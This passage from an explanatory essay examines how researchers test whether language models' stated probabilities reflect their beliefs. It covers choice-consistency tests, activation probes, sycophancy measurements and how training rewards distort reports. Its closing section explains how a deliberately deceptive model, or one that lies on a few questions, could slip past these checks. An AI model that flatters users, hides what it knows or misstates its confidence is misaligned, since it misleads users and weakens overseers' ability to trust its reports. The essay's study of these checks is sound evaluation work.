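| 80% | 67% | 67% |
| 90% | 82% | 75% |

Uneven penalties for errors and hedging toward 50% can both turn a belief of 80% into a forecast of 67%. A tester needs forecasts on both sides of 50% to tell them apart, because below 50% hedging raises the forecast while these penalties still lower it. If the beliefs are calibrated, the recalibration regression in log odds has a slope of one and an intercept of 0.69 with the uneven penalties, and a slope of two and an intercept of zero with the hedging.

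An intercept of 0.69 doesn't prove that a forecaster treats errors in one direction as worse than errors in the other, because an honest forecaster with the wrong prior could report exactly the same probabilities. If the prior odds are half what they should be, then by Bayes' rule the posterior odds will also be half what they should be, whatever the evidence. The models that gave low probabilities to biological hypotheses may have had either problem.

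### Reputation and prizes

Human forecasters may also shade their reports to look good. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani, 2006) compares two theories of this. In the first, forecasters want clients to think they are well informed. If clients take forecasts at face value, forecasters shade them towards the prior mean, the value people expected beforehand. If clients understand the forecasters' motives, forecasts become imprecise but are no longer shaded. In the second theory, forecasters compete for a single prize and exaggerate their differences from one another. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2012) later combined reputation, contests and bias in one model that researchers can fit to data.

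Shading towards the prior resembles hedging only when the prior is near 50%. If everyone expected 10% and a forecaster who believes 30% reports 20%, the report is further from 50% than the forecaster's belief.

People with an incentive to misreport may still report truthfully. In a laboratory experiment, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2023), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, found that many reports were truthful even when another report would have paid better. The people evaluating the reports also tended to treat accuracy as a sign of truthfulness. People evaluating language models can just as easily make this mistake.

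### Comparing probabilities with choices

If a model's stated probability is its belief, its decisions should follow from that probability. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models how likely a patient was to have a condition and, in a separate session, whether they would diagnose it, rule it out or defer. Among patients with the same stated probability, the model's choice should not predict who is ill.

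Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of being ill, and 30 of them are. It diagnoses the illness in 20 of the 100. If 12 of those 20 are ill (60%), compared with 18 of the other 80 (22.5%), the model's choices contain information that its stated probability left out. The test doesn't require calibration. If 50 of the 100 patients were ill, the model would still pass as long as the illness was equally common among the patients it diagnosed and those it didn't. This makes it a better test of reporting than the error regressions, which a model also fails when it honestly reports a wrong belief.

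Yamin and colleagues studied heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children, with 200 patients for each. All 16 combinations of model and condition failed the test. To measure how badly they failed, the researchers predicted who was ill from the model's stated probability alone, then from the probability and the model's choice together, and recorded how much the squared error fell.

| Model | Average fall in squared error | 95% interval |
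|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |

Another test checked whether choices shifted consistently towards diagnosis as the stated probability rose. The shift was clear in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly absent in one, Llama on fever.

In another version, the prompt included a statement that the answers would be scored with a squared-error rule. This changed GPT-5's and DeepSeek's probabilities about as much as repeating the original question did, but it changed Llama's much more. The GPT-5 and DeepSeek result is only weak evidence against uneven penalties for errors as an explanation for those models' reports, because mentioning a scoring rule in a prompt may not override what a model learned in training.

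Noise could explain some of the failures. If the stated number is the belief plus a random error, a choice based on the belief adds information that the number lacks, even when the model is honest. The model may also reach different beliefs in the two sessions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences in the reasoning. So a model could honestly state 30% in one session and act on a belief of 45% in another. A mismatch between words and actions can also reflect limited ability. This may be why the chemistry models wrote about exploring but stayed close to earlier experiments.

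The test can also miss a consistent misreport. A model that always halves its odds, and so reports a belief of 50% as 33%, passes both parts because its reports still contain all the information in its beliefs and rise when its beliefs do. To detect this, the tester has to know the probability at which the model should act.

Smolin and Wilder gave models such cut-offs in three equivalent forms. In the first, they told the model to act if the probability was above 33%. In the second, they offered it a bet that gained two points if the event happened and lost one if it did not. In the third, they penalized a missed case twice as heavily as a false alarm. A model that reported half its true odds but acted on its true beliefs would act whenever its stated probability was above 20%.

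GPT-5.6 Terra's probability cut-offs were close to the instructed ones. Weaker models were further off, and models often required a higher probability to place a bet than to act on an equivalent instruction. These differences could come from caution about betting or a failure to follow the instructions, so a wrong cut-off does not prove misreporting either.

The full study covered nine models and three tasks: screening for kidney disease, identifying the hidden enemy in the game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each model answered 16 prompts about each of 500 cases. Smolin and Wilder then tried to predict each answer from the others, using a single number to represent the model's belief. For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved more than 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined. This is good evidence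 that strong models' stated probabilities match how they act, at least in tasks like these, where the models had no obvious reason to mislead the tester.

### Comparing answers with activations

A probe is a small statistical model that predicts a fact from a language model's activations. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* trained probes on Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B to predict the true values of hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, in three games. The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers for four of the five hidden facts.

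A similar predictor trained on the visible game history approached the probes' accuracy in predicting the opponent's strategy, but was near chance for facts that required more calculation. The activations must therefore have contained partly worked-out answers, so the probes were not doing all the inference themselves.

This shows that the models contained the information, but not that they believed it and hid it. The probe used the correct answers to learn which pattern in the activations to look for, and the language model did not have those answers. The study therefore defines an "internal belief" as the most accurate information that a simple probe can extract.

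The models' play is also evidence against concealment. In the simplest game, the best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. A player hiding knowledge to win would presumably have used it. When the researchers pushed the activations in the direction the probe had found, choices in that game moved closer to the intended ones in only about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the result was no better than chance.

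A tester can sometimes recover the "hidden" information without a probe. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small Qwen model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. The model always answered "yes", although half of the conclusions were invalid. Given one valid and one invalid conclusion, a probe would rank the valid one higher 96% of the time. The log-odds of "yes" against "no", calculated from the model's token probabilities, would do so 89% of the time.

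The model's log-odds contained the right information but were shifted so far towards "yes" that its answer never changed. Subtracting one constant from them raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Penalising one kind of error more than the other produces the same kind of constant shift, but here it looks much more like a bias towards one word than a strategy. In an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe ranked conclusions only slightly better than the token probabilities did (98.9% against 98.0%). Villuri and colleagues call knowledge "concealed" when a probe can find it but the token probabilities do not reflect it. Even this term describes where the information is lost and does not imply an intention to hide it.

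Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained a probe on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast news events. The probe predicted whether the model's answer would turn out to be right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. When the model stated about 93% confidence, it was right only 70% of the time.

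However, the probe was no better than stated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones. It ranked a right answer above a wrong one 75.6% of the time, and stated confidence did so 75.8% of the time. The probe's main advantage was that it had learned from outcomes how often the model was right, so a fairer comparison would adjust the stated confidence using the same outcomes. Sarfati and colleagues did this on mathematics problems with a model trained for good calibration, and the adjusted confidence had a slightly smaller gap than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

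In another model, GLM-4.5-Air, the probe was also better than the model's stated confidence at ranking answers (78% against 69%). The model's activations therefore contained some information about correctness that its stated confidence did not reflect. But the model may have been unable to use that information when stating its confidence.

Sarfati and colleagues also removed news articles from the forecaster's prompt one at a time. In 460 cases the stated probability moved by more than 5 points, and in 107 of these the written reasoning changed no more than it would between repeated runs. In these cases the probe's output usually moved in the same direction as the stated probability, so they describe the probe as a lie detector. But removing the article did change the stated probability every time. The explanation was incomplete, which is a different fault from stating a probability the model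 doesn't believe.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering someone too much. It is hard to measure because a user's opinion can also be evidence, so a model that moves towards it may be updating sensibly. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) uses two comparisons to separate sycophancy from sensible updating.

First, they asked each model for the probability of an outcome under three conditions. The prompt included no opinion, a named third person's belief that the outcome would occur, or the same belief attributed to the user. If the probability moved more for the user's belief than for the third person's, the extra movement counts as sycophancy. Second, they asked each model for its prior and for the probability of the evidence if the outcome occurs and if it does not. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior that the model's own numbers imply.

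Suppose a model gives an outcome a prior probability of 40% and estimates that the evidence has a 60% chance of appearing if the outcome occurs and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Its posterior should be 0.24/(0.24 + 0.18), or 57%. If it gives 65% when a third person believes the outcome will occur and 75% when the user does, attributing the belief to the user adds 0.48 in log-odds. The 75% answer is also 18 percentage points above the posterior implied by the model's own estimates.

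The tasks were predicting how conversations would end, judging whether actions were moral, and judging whether they were culturally acceptable. The last column below shows how much the average extra shift would move a 50% forecast.

| Model | Extra shift for the user, log-odds | 50% would become |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.163 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.624 | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 59% |
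| Phi-4 14B | 0.201 | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.075 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.069 | 52% |

All the shifts were statistically significant, but the last two were very small. GPT-4o mini shifted by 0.323 when the opinion came from a third person, so most of its shift in response to the user's opinion would have occurred with anyone's opinion. The extra shift for the user may also be partly reasonable, since users can know more than strangers about the situation they describe.

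The comparison with the Bayesian posterior is less informative. That posterior leaves out the user's opinion, so giving the opinion any weight can count as an error. The models were far from the posterior before anyone expressed an opinion, with a typical error of about 0.3, and adding the user's opinion changed the error by no more than 0.06 overall. Atwell and colleagues report that sycophancy increased the error when the model's answer was already above the posterior. This follows from arithmetic, because they looked at cases where the user's opinion raised the answer.

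They also trained Llama 3.2 1B to give answers closer to its own Bayesian posterior. After fine-tuning on its most consistent answers, the model's extra shift toward an opinion when it was the user's rather than a third person's fell from 1.163 to 0.120. But the model now deferred to a third person nearly as much as to the user. Its response to a third person's opinion rose from about zero to 0.657, while the total effect of a user's opinion fell only from 1.161 to 0.776.

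Atwell and colleagues make no claim about the models' internal states, and their measure can't distinguish a model that the user persuaded from one that only said it agreed. After the model states a probability, a tester could ask it to make a decision that depends on whether the probability is above a known cut-off, although a sycophantic model might also choose the option the user seemed to want.

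### What training rewards

Proper scoring rules such as the Brier score reward forecasters for reporting what they believe, but the training algorithm only compares the stated number with a target and has no access to the model's beliefs. If a model had mistaken beliefs but learned to correct for them in its answers, it would get a perfect reward for stating numbers it did not believe.

The choice of training target also matters. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) trained small Qwen models to match the prices of the 512 busiest markets on Polymarket, instead of waiting for the outcomes. The models read a short news summary for each question.

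| Target | Report with the highest expected reward |
|---|---|
| Outcome | The chance of the event, given what the model knows |
| Market price | The average price the model should expect, given what it knows |

A model's best estimate of an event's probability is the same as its best prediction of the market price if the price fully reflects the evidence available to the model. Otherwise, the two can differ. If the model has good evidence for 70% but predicts a market price of 55%, training on prices rewards it for answering 55%. This trains the model to predict traders' opinions, including their mistakes.

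Market prices are less noisy targets than event outcomes. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, its outcome gives a target of either 0 or 1, while a good market gives a target close to 0.6. Training improved the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from −1.66 to −0.42, compared with −0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the score measured agreement with market prices, so it does not show that the small model was better at predicting events.

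When Levy trained models on outcomes, they ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy attributes this to noise, but these models also had different questions and got their information from old versions of Wikipedia pages. In a note added in October 2026, Levy says a flaw in the training method weakens the results for outcomes.

The method generates several answers to each question and rewards each one by how far its score exceeds the group's average. It then divides this difference by the group's standard deviation, which can make a proper scoring rule improper. Suppose an event has an 80% chance, and half the answers say 80% while the other half say 100%.

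| | Event happens (80%) | Event does not happen (20%) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward for saying 80% | −0.04 | −0.64 | −0.16 |
| Brier reward for saying 100% | 0 | −1 | −0.20 |
| After rescaling, saying 80% | −1 | +1 | −0.6 |
| After rescaling, saying 100% | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |

The Brier score favours 80%, the correct answer. Rescaling makes the small gain when the event happens count as much as the large loss when it does not, so training pushes the model towards 100%. The training method would then cause overconfidence even though the scoring rule was proper. But this would not obviously explain why Levy's models settled at 50%.

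### How a dishonest forecaster can pass

A forecaster can conceal information and still appear efficient. In the earlier announcement example, the forecasts were calibrated even though the model ignored the announcements. If a model ignored them deliberately, and the tester didn't know it had seen them, the tester would find nothing that predicted its errors.

Occasional lies are also hard to detect. Suppose an otherwise efficient model gives a probability 40 percentage points too low on 5 of 1,000 questions. Its average error rises by 0.002, while the standard error of that average is about 0.014 if the Brier score is 0.2. The Brier score rises by only 0.0008. A test on the whole set is unlikely to detect these errors, even if those are the five questions on which someone most wanted to mislead the user.

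A careful liar can act on the probability it stated, so comparing reports with choices doesn't solve this problem. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model that passes both parts of their test behaves like some roughly rational decision maker who holds the stated belief. They point out that a sophisticated enough deceiver could do the same.

Changing a model's incentive to misreport while keeping its information the same would give better evidence. Suppose the model gives a probability of 50% when nobody benefits from a low forecast and 30% when someone does. If that gap is larger than the variation between repeated answers, the incentive has affected the report. Smolin and Wilder note that MASK, a test of lying, likewise assumes that models have beliefs a tester can elicit and compare with their statements. But an incentive can also bias the belief itself, as may have happened with the models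 whose numerical estimates shifted towards good news as they reasoned.
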